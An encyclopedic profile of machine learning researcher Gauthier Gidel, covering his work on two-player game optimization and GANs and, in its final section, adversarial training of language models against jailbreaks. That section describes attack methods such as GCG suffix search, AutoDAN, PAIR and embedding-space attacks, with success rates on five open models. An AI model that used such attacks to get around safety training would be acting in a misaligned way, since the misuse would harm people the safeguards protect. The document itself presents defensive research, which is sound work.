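# Gauthier Gidel: career and research, from game optimization to the robustness of language models

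## Education, appointments and collaborators

Gauthier Gidel is a machine learning researcher at Université de Montréal and at Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. He trained as a mathematician in Paris and wrote a doctorate in Montréal on games between learning systems, in which two models train at the same time and the success of each depends on the other. His later work turned towards robustness, the study of how an attacker can make a trained model misbehave and how to prevent it. CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that funds his chair, describes his field in its profile *Gauthier Gidel* as generative modelling (building models that produce new data, such as images) and "multi-objective learning, such as alignment or adversarial robustness". Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

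All of this work draws on a few basic ideas. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often many millions of numbers, to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Each step replaces the parameters w with w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is the step size. The minus sign is needed because the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of steepest increase.

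Things get harder with more than one player. In a talk at Mila, *Two-player Games in the Era of Machine Learning*, Gidel (2020) explained that how well a single player does depends only on the environment, while in a game the result also depends on the opponents. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short) is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

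The talk used rock-paper-scissors as an example. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the two players' scores always add up to zero. No single move is best, because every move loses to another. A player who picks among the three at random, with equal chances, cannot be exploited. When both players do this, they are at an equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by switching strategies.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made this kind of contest into a training method, the generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, turns random noise into fake data, typically images. A second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the fakes from real data, while the generator learns to produce fakes that the discriminator classifies as real.

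Someone attacking a model and someone defending it are also two players with opposed aims. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, adding a little carefully chosen noise to a photograph can make an image classifier name the wrong object. Gidel already listed adversarial examples among directions for future work in a 2020 talk. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from text and generate text, have a related weakness. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes the model answer anyway.

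### From Paris to Montréal

Gidel studied mathematics at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, a small and very selective school that trains many of France's academics. He completed the first year of a master's degree there and earned the school's own diploma. He did the second year at a sister school, ENS Cachan, in a programme that combined mathematics, machine learning and computer science. CIFAR gives no years for these degrees.

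His earliest listed work already concerned games. It is a text in French on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a method for optimization under constraints, and how to extend it to saddle points. A saddle point is the equilibrium of a game in which one player tries to lower a quantity and the other tries to raise it. He then wrote a paper in English on the same subject with Tony Jebara and Simon Lacoste-Julien, which they presented at a workshop in 2016 and published in 2017.

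Lacoste-Julien became Gidel's doctoral supervisor. According to Mila's *Simon Lacoste-Julien*, he worked for several years as a researcher at the ENS in Paris and at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, before returning to his home city of Montréal in 2016. The two probably met in Paris, and Gidel probably followed him to Montréal. This is consistent with an old ENS web page on which Gidel says he is no longer a master's student there and gives a new address in Montréal.

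That address was at DIRO, the Département d'informatique et de recherche opérationnelle of Université de Montréal. The department covers computer science and operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. Gidel also belonged to the Montréal Institute for Learning Algorithms, the earlier name of Mila. Mila's professors are members of the institute while holding posts at Université de Montréal, McGill and other institutions. By October 2020 Mila had 450 machine learning researchers, according to JusticIA's *Professor Catherine Régis joins Mila as an associate academic member* (2020).

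DIRO gave Gidel excellence grants in 2017 and 2018. On 28 November 2018 he took his predoctoral examination, in which a doctoral student defends work done so far and plans for the rest. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who founded Mila, chaired the jury, whose other members were Lacoste-Julien and Ioannis Mitliagkas, a specialist in optimization. Gidel's slides, *Efficient Saddle Point Optimization for Modern Machine Learning* (Gidel, 2018), cover three projects: the Frank-Wolfe work, a study of how momentum (a common way of speeding up gradient descent) affects games, and a new mathematical treatment of GANs. All three concern the same practical problem, that methods which work well for one model with one loss can cycle instead of converging when two models train against each other.

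Gidel won a 2019 graduate fellowship from Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, under almost exactly the same title. Ten students in Canada received one that year. The University of Waterloo's *Priyank Jaini receives prestigious 2019 Borealis AI Graduate Fellowship* (2019), about another winner, reported that each fellowship came with $10,000 and the chance of an internship in one of the institute's laboratories. Gidel told RBC Borealis that the award was "a sort of peer recognition".

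Gidel lists three internships during his doctorate on his website. One was with Sierra, a machine learning team that INRIA and the ENS run together in Paris. The other two were in industry, and each led to a paper. At Element AI, then a Montréal start-up, Gidel and colleagues examined whether GANs trained on real data actually show the circling that theory predicts. At DeepMind in London, he studied whether a single pair of neural networks can reach something close to an equilibrium in games where theory calls for a random mixture of strategies.

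Gidel presented both papers in the talk at Mila and DIRO on 7 April 2020. His doctoral thesis, *Multi-player games in the era of machine learning*, has nearly the same title as the talk and is undated in his publication list.

### Professor and chair holder

On 20 August 2020, four months after the talk, Mila (2020) announced thirteen new faculty members, including Gidel, an assistant professor at DIRO. He became one of four new "core academic members", with Guy Wolf, Golnoosh Farnadi and David Rolnick. Wolf had already been an associate member for more than a year. Ten other researchers joined as associate members.

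Gidel received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair with the new post or soon after. In 2017 the Canadian government appointed CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to develop and lead a national AI strategy, and the chairs are the main means of carrying it out. Chair holders work as professors at Canadian universities, and the chair gives them long-term funding for research and for training students. Candidates are nominated by one of the country's three national AI institutes, which are Mila, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

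Sources differ by a year on when Gidel's chair began. CIFAR's profile dates the appointment to 2020, whereas Davidson (2021), in *Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program surges past 100*, announced it on 19 January 2021 and placed him in the 2021 cohort. The simplest explanation is that CIFAR made the appointment weeks or months before announcing it. Mila (2021) reported that the cohort's 29 members brought the total to 109, and that $86.5 million had been allocated to recruiting and keeping researchers since 2017. Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, counted 143 chairs in May 2026.

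CIFAR renewed Gidel's chair in October 2025. *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025) explains that each chair in that round, new or renewed, carries five years of funding. Asked what the first term had made possible, Gidel singled out hiring a postdoctoral researcher, Quentin Bertrand, early in his career as a professor. The two have studied what happens when generative models train on data that earlier models produced. Such data is increasingly common on the web, where developers get much of their training data. With colleagues, they proved that repeated retraining stays stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. Gidel told Brooks that the pair had been "pioneering" this theory. He also said that the chair had let him build a group that fit his philosophy of research, and that the group now had momentum.

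Mila's profile page, *Gauthier Gidel*, still lists Gidel as an assistant professor. His group on that page includes four doctoral students, two master's students, a postdoctoral researcher and a visitor from the Technical University of Munich. Gidel has also been a long-term visitor at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, a centre for the theory of computing that hosts researchers for programmes on particular subjects. LawZero, which works on AI safety, and IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montréal, also list him.

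His profile lists generative models, machine learning theory, optimization and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as his research topics. A good part of his recent work concerns safety, which is not on the list. The profile includes papers on faster image generators and planning in games, as well as an attack that hides instructions for a model in an image, a method for steering an LLM away from dishonest answers, and a game-theoretic model of when companies in an AI race choose to publish their systems. The last treats AI developers as players and analyzes their equilibria, much as his doctoral work did for networks.

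### Collaborators

Lacoste-Julien is Gidel's longest-standing collaborator. He co-authored the 2016 saddle-point paper, most of Gidel's doctoral papers and work as late as 2022. According to Mila, he is now a full professor at Université de Montréal, associate scientific director of Mila and head of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal.

Mitliagkas first co-wrote a paper with Gidel in 2018, the paper on momentum, some months before he sat on the predoctoral jury. In 2020 the two published three papers with other co-authors on the limits to how fast any method can solve a game and on how to come close to those limits. Waïss Azizian co-wrote all three and was first author of two.

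Hugo Berard became a co-author a year before Mitliagkas, on a 2017 paper about GANs. He then shared first authorship with Gidel on the two GAN studies that mattered most to the doctorate, the mathematical treatment published in 2019 and the Element AI paper of 2020. Gidel's subject began to shift in 2020, when he, Berard and Joey Bose published *Adversarial Example Games* as equal contributors. The paper treats the making of adversarial examples as a game. Bose remains a regular co-author, including on the recent papers about image generators.

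The student David Dobre first appears on Gidel's publication list in 2022, on a paper led by Eduard Gorbunov about optimization in games with very noisy gradient measurements. Dobre later moved into robustness, where the group came to include Sophie Xhonneux, another student, and Leo Schwinn and Stephan Günnemann, two researchers at the Technical University of Munich. These three belong to the language-model period of Gidel's work. The list of papers on the French version of Mila's page *Gauthier Gidel* reflects this change. It includes both an attack on the internal representations of open-source LLMs and a study of two-player games in which a model learns Connect-4 by playing against itself.

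### Teaching and community work

In winter 2021, his first term as a professor to begin after the chair appointment, Gidel taught a graduate course at DIRO on game theory and machine learning (IFT 6756). The course met online twice a week from 12 January because of the pandemic. In *Game Theory and ML course*, Gidel planned two weeks on the basic concepts of both fields, two or three on GANs, three on the optimization of games, and three or four on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Invited talks and student presentations filled the remaining weeks. The whole grade came from a project, with a written report and a presentation, and students had to attend at least 80% of the classes.

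The syllabus follows the doctorate fairly closely, and its reading list includes Gidel's research subjects, such as momentum and the training of GANs. The list also goes beyond the thesis to cover programs that play poker, Go and StarCraft II, as well as Diplomacy, where players negotiate and form alliances, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Diplomacy and Hanabi are not two-player zero-sum games.

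Outside the university, Gidel co-organized a series of workshops on smooth games at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In a smooth game, each player's loss varies gradually with the parameters, so gradients exist and methods like gradient descent apply. GANs are the standard example. He also organized the first three editions of the blog post track at ICLR, another leading conference. Researchers submit posts that explain or re-examine published work, and the posts are peer-reviewed like conference papers.

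## Training two models against each other: the doctoral work and what followed

When a single model trains by gradient descent, a small enough step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. This isn't guaranteed when two models train against each other, because each model's step changes the loss that the other is trying to lower. This causes the cycling that Gidel's doctoral work tried to prevent.

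### Why gradient descent can fail

In the simplest example, one player chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses a number y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can change the product by moving alone.

The gradient of xy is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y. If both players step at the same time with step size η, the updates are:

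- x becomes x − ηy
- y becomes y + ηx

With η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.5), then (0.75, 1), then (0.25, 1.375). They circle the equilibrium and drift away from it because each combined step is at right angles to the line between their position and the equilibrium. The step is tangent to the circle they are on, so it ends outside that circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η², or 1.25 here. After ten steps, the distance has grown from 1 to about 3.05. A smaller step slows the drift but cannot stop it, since 1 + η² is greater than 1 for any step size.

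Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, used this game to compare several methods. One was extragradient, which the mathematician G. Korpelevich published in 1976. The players first take a trial step, compute the gradients at the trial point, and then use those gradients for a real step from where they started:

- trial step: x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx
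- real step: x becomes x − ηy′ and y becomes y + ηx′

From (1, 0), the trial point is (1, 0.5) and the real step leads to (0.75, 0.5). The gradients at the trial point point in a different direction, so the real step goes partly inwards. Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, or 0.8125, and after ten steps the distance is about 0.35. The method converges on this game for any step size below 1, but it computes two gradients per step instead of one.

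### The variational inequality

The same paper proposed a general way to describe such games. Let ω stand for the parameters of both players together. Let F(ω) be the list formed by each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameters. In the example, F = (y, −x), with a minus sign because maximizing xy means minimizing −xy. The variational inequality asks for a point ω* in the allowed set such that

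F(ω*) · (ω − ω*) ≥ 0 for every allowed ω.

This condition means that no small allowed move by either player would lower that player's loss. Without constraints, the condition is F(ω*) = 0. If each player's loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in that player's own parameters, any point that satisfies the condition is an equilibrium. Neural networks' losses are not convex, so a point may satisfy the condition without being an equilibrium, although every equilibrium still satisfies it.

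This description helps because the losses alone can be misleading. At the starting point (1, 0), the product xy is 0, as it is at the equilibrium, even though increasing y would raise it. F distinguishes the two points, since it is (0, −1) at the start and zero at the equilibrium. F is also not the gradient of any single function. If it were, that function's slope in x would be y and its slope in y would be −x, and no function has both. Gradient steps are therefore not lowering any single loss. Gidel said in his 2020 talk that "the losses do not matter." F, which he called the vector field of the game, governs training. The description also covers games that are not zero-sum, including the version of GANs that most developers used, in which the generator has its own loss.

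### Frank-Wolfe and a conjecture that proved false

Gidel's earlier work with Jebara and Lacoste-Julien dealt with games in which the players face constraints. For example, a player's choice may be a list of probabilities, which must add up to 1. A gradient step can leave the allowed set, and finding the nearest allowed point is sometimes too slow. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm avoids this problem. At each step it finds the allowed point s that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves a fraction γ of the way from the current point z to s. The new point, (1 − γ)z + γs, is also allowed when the set is convex.

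In *Frank-Wolfe Algorithms for Saddle Point Problems* (2016), Gidel, Jebara and Lacoste-Julien had both players do this at the same time. The usual convergence proof fails here because the two players' progress enters the calculation with opposite signs and can cancel out. The paper therefore assumes that each player's loss curves strongly enough compared with the influence the players have on each other. Under that condition, it proves that on polytopes (sets with flat faces, such as the set of all probability lists) the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, apart from some steps that make no progress. This was the first convergence proof for a Frank-Wolfe method for saddle points on polytopes, and it partly answered a 1984 conjecture by Janice Hammond. In one experiment the method still converged quickly when the condition failed, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

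They also tried a game in which two universities compete for students by pairing them up in dormitory rooms. The number of constraints needed to describe all possible pairings grows exponentially with the number of students, which makes projection impractical. Frank-Wolfe only requires finding the best pairing, which a known algorithm does quickly. The method worked with up to 256 students.

The paper stated a belief about the speed of fictitious play that turned out to be wrong. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player repeatedly gives the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. The paper's method is the same as fictitious play when the payoff is linear in each player's choice, as with xy, and the step size is 1/(t + 1). The players' average moves converge to an equilibrium, and Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error falls at least as fast as 1/√t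 after t rounds. In 2014 Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted this for games in which an adversary chooses between equally good moves. Gidel and colleagues considered such an adversary unrealistic. In their experiments the error had always fallen at least as fast as 1/√t, and they believed that the conjecture held for realistic ways of breaking ties.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten moves per player in which the error falls no faster than t^(−1/3), however the players break ties. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds at Karlin's rate and about 1,000 times as many in Wang's game. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play moves between them so that each copy undoes progress made in the others. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) goes further,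 with a family of games whose rates can be arbitrarily slow powers of t. The games and proofs were developed with ChatGPT and Gemini, and a version was also written for the proof checker Lean. Ordinary experiments were unlikely to turn up such specially built counterexamples. Karlin's rate does hold for some games, including generalized rock-paper-scissors, but it is not yet known which properties of a game guarantee it.

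### Testing the methods on GANs

For GANs, Gidel and colleagues studied two remedies besides extragradient. The first is to average the parameters during training, which helps when the players update in turn, as they often do in GAN training. In the game xy, updating in turn neither diverges nor converges. With the same step size and starting point as before, the distance to the equilibrium stays between about 0.89 and 1.15 forever. But the average of the positions approaches the equilibrium, at a distance proportional to 1/t after t steps. If the players update at the same time, they drift outwards so fast that the average diverges too.

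The second remedy, which they called extrapolation from the past, is a version of extragradient that needs only one new gradient per step, because the players take the trial step with the gradient they stored at the previous trial point. Gidel and his coauthors acknowledged that researchers in online learning had already found the same update. They added a proof that it converges for any strongly monotone F, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step. F is monotone if (F(ω) − F(ω′)) · (ω − ω′) is never negative, which is the counterpart for games of a convex loss. It is strongly monotone if this quantity is also at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between ω and ω′. The game xy is monotone but not strongly so, because the quantity is always zero.

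They then trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured quality by the inception score, which is high when an image classifier recognizes a clear object in each generated image and the objects vary. All the methods used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each parameter. The table gives the best scores for the stronger of the two network designs, averaged over five runs.

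| Training method | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks updated at once | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Five discriminator updates per generator update | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Extragradient | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| Extrapolation from the past | 7.84 | 8.01 |

Extragradient with averaging beat the previous best score of 8.2. Much of the gain came from averaging, which takes almost no extra computation. Updating the networks in turn and averaging scored higher than extragradient alone. With averaging, the variant that requires less computation only matched ordinary alternating updates. On the weaker design, extragradient raised the score from 6.05 to 6.38, and averaging didn't improve it further.

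The theory does not fully explain these results. The proofs assume that F is monotone, which is generally not true for GANs made of neural networks. The paper states this, and it gives no convergence proof for the Adam versions used in its experiments.

### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one:

ω(t+1) = ω(t) − ηF(ω(t)) + β(ω(t) − ω(t−1)).

With a single loss, developers usually choose a positive momentum coefficient β, often around 0.9, so that steps in a consistent direction build up speed. In a game, the extra speed can push the players further out as they circle. GAN researchers had been choosing smaller and smaller values, and some of the most successful papers used no momentum. In *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018), Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues asked whether β should be negative, and compared negative momentum to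 friction, which damps oscillations.

Their main theorem is about bilinear games, in which the payoff is linear in each player's parameters. If the players update in turn, the first with momentum β = −1/2 and the second with none, their distance from an equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step. They proved that simultaneous updates, by contrast, diverge for every β of −1/16 or above, and a numerical search over more negative values found none that converged.

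In the game xy with step size 0.5, negative momentum reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 6% per step in the long run. Extragradient reduces it by about 19% per step and, although it computes two gradients each time, still makes more progress per gradient. Negative momentum is appealing because it only requires changing one setting in existing software.

They also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing. Negative momentum generally gave better images, but they varied only the discriminator's momentum and kept the generator's at 0.5. Their explanation is that negative momentum slows the discriminator's learning and leaves the generator with more useful gradients. The theory instead says that negative momentum damps a rotation, so the experiments support using negative momentum more than they support the theory behind it.

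### Where GAN training ends up

Until then, the evidence that GANs rotate came from toy games. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for rotation in GANs trained on real images. They drew a straight line from the networks' initial parameters to their final ones and measured the angle between this line and F at points along it. The cosine of this angle switches sign abruptly at the end of the line if the players are heading straight for a solution, and shows a bump there if they are circling.

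They also computed eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how F changes around a point. Positive real parts mean the point attracts the players, and imaginary parts mean they rotate around it. In the game xy, the eigenvalues are i and −i, so the players rotate around the point without being attracted to it.

The group trained GANs with two different losses on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Rotation appeared in every case, usually mixed with attraction. This justified using xy as a test case and using methods designed to handle rotation.

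At an equilibrium, each network should be at a minimum of its own loss while the other stays fixed. The second, more surprising finding was that the generator always ended at a saddle point instead, where some changes to its parameters would have lowered its loss with the discriminator held fixed. With one of the losses on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was also at a saddle point. The GANs still produced good images.

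The generator can stay at a saddle point because, when it starts to move downhill, the discriminator adjusts and turns that direction into an uphill one. Similarly, a ball rolls off a still saddle but stays in the middle of one that rotates fast enough. Most, but not all, of the final points were stable in this sense. Berard and colleagues concluded that a GAN may not need to reach an equilibrium to work well, and questioned whether equilibria with good performance exist.

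### Equilibria for networks of limited size

Gidel's DeepMind project examined whether an equilibrium exists when two networks are trained against each other. Earlier theory treated each network as a single move, like rock or paper, and so required a random mixture of many networks, but in practice developers trained one generator and one discriminator. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a generator fed with random noise already produces random outputs, so a single network can be a mixed strategy.

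Their proof has three steps:

1. The payoff is complicated as a function of the networks' parameters, but simple as a function of what the networks compute. If the players may also use mixtures of networks, a classical theorem guarantees an equilibrium.
2. A mixture of a limited number of networks comes within any chosen error ε of this equilibrium.
3. One larger network can imitate a mixture of smaller ones closely.

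It follows that there is a pair of large networks, called a limited-capacity equilibrium, in which neither can lose by much more than ε to any sufficiently small opponent. The limit on the opponent's size is restrictive because it grows only with roughly the square root of the networks' own size, so making the networks four times as large about doubles it. The theorem also requires that the noise be a single number and that the payoff be linear in what each network computes. The Wasserstein GAN, a well-known type of GAN, meets the condition on the payoff, but the original GAN does not.

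The theorem shows that such a pair exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. To test whether it could, the authors trained two networks on a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and try to win as many as possible. They used three battlefields and 16-dimensional noise, a setting the theorem doesn't cover. The networks became harder to exploit as training progressed. They learned to avoid both dividing troops evenly and putting them all in one place, since either strategy loses to an opponent who concentrates on two battlefields.

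The theorem is consistent with the finding about saddle points because it concerns the best available pair, and only against weaker opponents. Berard and colleagues studied the points where training stops, and measured them against the opponent's full range of small adjustments.

### Later proofs and the decline of GANs

Gidel continued to work on extragradient as a professor. In a paper he lists for the 2022 AISTATS conference, Gidel, Eduard Gorbunov and Nicolas Loizou proved an O(1/K) rate for the method's last iterate on monotone problems, meaning that after K steps the error, measured by the squared length of F, is at most a constant divided by K. The last iterate is the point at which the method stops, as opposed to an average over all its steps. The result matters because developers often keep the final model. A second paper from that year, with Gorbunov and Adrien Taylor, studied the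 last iterate of the optimistic gradient method, a close relative of extrapolation from the past.

By then GANs were becoming less popular. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, have replaced them in most image generators. A diffusion model trains with a single loss and has no opponent, so it avoids the problem of two players circling each other. The scores and recommended settings in the GAN papers therefore have much less practical value than they did in 2019.

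The theorems on extragradient and variational inequalities do not depend on images, and the same mathematics applies to other min-max problems. Gidel and colleagues mention poker, StarCraft II and the training of classifiers to resist adversarial examples. The practical benefit for these problems is less certain, because neural networks break the monotonicity assumption in them, as they do in GANs, and the measured improvements came from GANs. The problems also differ in structure. In adversarial training, for instance, Gidel and colleagues accept that a solution in which one player moves first may make more sense than an equilibrium.

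Gidel's work on optimization has also moved beyond games. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, a May 2025 paper he wrote with Damien Ferbach and others, returns to momentum, but for one model with one loss. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the data. The paper finds that, in a simplified mathematical model of training, ordinary momentum does not improve the exponent that describes how fast the loss falls with more training, but momentum settings that depend on the size of the model do.

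## Defending models against hostile inputs: from image classifiers to language models

Starting in 2020, Gidel also worked on the game between a model's developer and an attacker who alters the model's inputs, first images and later text.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on the worst inputs an attacker could find within set limits. As a min-max problem, this is

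min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in T(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is an input, y is its correct label, and f_θ(x + δ) is the model's answer after the attacker adds the change δ. T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make, which for images is usually every change up to a fixed size ε. The attacker controls the max inside the brackets, and the developer controls the min.

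A linear classifier shows why small changes to an image can do so much damage. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, then adds the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". An attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which is hard to see. Lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising the others reduces the total by 1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.31. This is enough to change the label of a picture with a total of 0.2 from "cat" to "dog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01, too little to change the label.

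A simple formula gives the worst change for a linear classifier, but no such formula exists for neural networks. Developers approximate the worst change by taking small gradient steps that raise the loss and stay within the limit. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced adversarial training, took a single step. Aleksander Madry and colleagues later showed that image classifiers trained this way still fail against multi-step attacks, and that training on multi-step attacks works much better.

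The training loop computes a new attack for each batch of examples and then updates the model once. Unlike a GAN's discriminator, the attacker has no parameters that carry over between batches. The language-model defence that Gidel later worked on used a standard variant of Adam for training rather than extragradient. His doctoral work contributed more to how the problem was framed than to the algorithms.

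### Image classifiers and certificates

Gidel lists two early papers on adversarial examples. Four of the seven people who wrote *Adversarial Example Games*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2020, had written the GAN papers together. Gidel wrote the second paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2021, with Sébastien Bubeck, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and Rémi Tachet des Combes. They proved that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples on two-layer neural networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so flawed training data can't be the only cause of the weakness. One step is also enough in the linear example, because the gradient of the score is the list of weights.

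With adversarial training, a developer can only test the model against attacks that exist, and researchers have repeatedly broken such defences with newer attacks. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that, for a given image, no change within a stated distance will alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The proof doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds of change, such as rotating the image. A certified answer can also be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's answer is both correct and certified.

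One way to get certificates is to limit how fast the classifier's scores can change. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the most its output can move per unit of movement in its input. If every layer's constant is at most 1, so is the whole network's, because the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Changing the input by ε then moves each class's score by at most ε, and the gap between the top two scores by at most 2ε. For ε = 0.14, any gap above 0.28 gives a certificate.

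Limiting the network in this way also makes it less accurate. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, tried a remedy that had already helped adversarial training, which was to add training images made by a diffusion model. Gidel and Schwinn were among the authors. They trained on CIFAR-10, with 30% real and 70% generated images in each pass through the data, and tested two limits on the attacker:

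- With a limit of 36/255 on the total change (the square root of the summed squares), certified accuracy reached 69.05%, 3.95 percentage points above the previous best.
- With a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value, it reached 41.78%, a gain of 1.39 points.

The first limit restricts the attacker much more. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, each number can change by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The two classifiers correctly classified 81.42% and 54.75% of unaltered images, while ordinary classifiers score well above 90%.

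In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of the work, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues also varied the number of generated images from 50,000 to 10 million. Using more than one million added little, even for larger models, whereas earlier work on adversarial training had found that larger models keep benefiting. The gains were greatest where the extra images most reduced the gap between a classifier's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. This suggests that the generated images mainly prevent overfitting, and that more of them will not raise certified accuracy to the level of ordinary accuracy.

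### Adversarial training for language models

An LLM reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only swap a token for another token, so attacking text requires searching among combinations. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens. The best-known search method, GCG, uses gradients to pick promising swaps, but it still has to run the model on hundreds of candidates at every step.

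In early 2024 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used GCG in R2D2, the first adversarial training method that made an LLM more robust against a range of attacks, but it required a great deal of computation. Later that year Xhonneux, Alessandro Sordoni of Microsoft Research, Günnemann, Gidel and Schwinn attacked the embeddings instead, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. An embedding is a list of numbers, so the training program can shift it slightly in any direction, and the gradient gives the direction that makes a harmful answer more likely. They let each token's embedding move only a short distance, which for Mistral-7B was 5% of the average embedding's length.

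Ten such steps were enough, and each takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. That makes 20 passes per training example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Over all of training, R2D2 needed about 166 million passes, while the two new methods needed about 234,000 and 553,000. One model update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2, although R2D2 also used batches four times as large.

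The shifted embeddings generally don't correspond to any text a user could type, so training on them might have protected the models only against an attack that ordinary users can't carry out. The paper's main question was whether the protection would extend to real jailbreaks.

### What the loss terms do

The first method, CAT (from "continuous adversarial training"), has a loss with three terms. Each harmful request x in the training data comes with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack δ makes ŷ as likely as possible. The model then trains to lower the sum of:

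- the toward loss, −log p(y | x + δ), which falls as the refusal becomes more likely under attack
- the away loss, log p(ŷ | x + δ), which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely under attack
- the utility loss, −log p(answer | question) on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful.

The first two terms have weight 0.5 and the third has weight 1. There are seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Without the utility loss, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing every request. The away loss needs a cutoff because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. In early experiments, this loss tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests.

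The attacker aims for one particular harmful answer, while the model's loss also includes the refusal and the ordinary conversations. These objectives are not exact opposites, so the game isn't zero-sum and is no longer quite the min-max problem above.

The second method, CAPO, compares the model with its original version instead of using ordinary conversations. Let h be the increase in the log-probability of the refusal since training began, minus the corresponding increase for the harmful answer. CAPO measures the new model's probabilities under attack and the original's without one. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer should be about 7.4 times what they were originally. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, so training doesn't favor pushing refusals to an extreme.

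### Results on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT on five open models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and CAPO on the two smallest. All five were small even in 2024 and are now old. They attacked the models with GCG, which adds a string of tokens to the request, and with AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce readable jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. It also gives scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

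| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
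| Mistral-7B | original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.04 | 95% |

The protection carried over to text. GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, but PAIR still worked on Mistral-7B most of the time, and CAT gave Phi-3-Mini no protection against PAIR. With only 40 requests, a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

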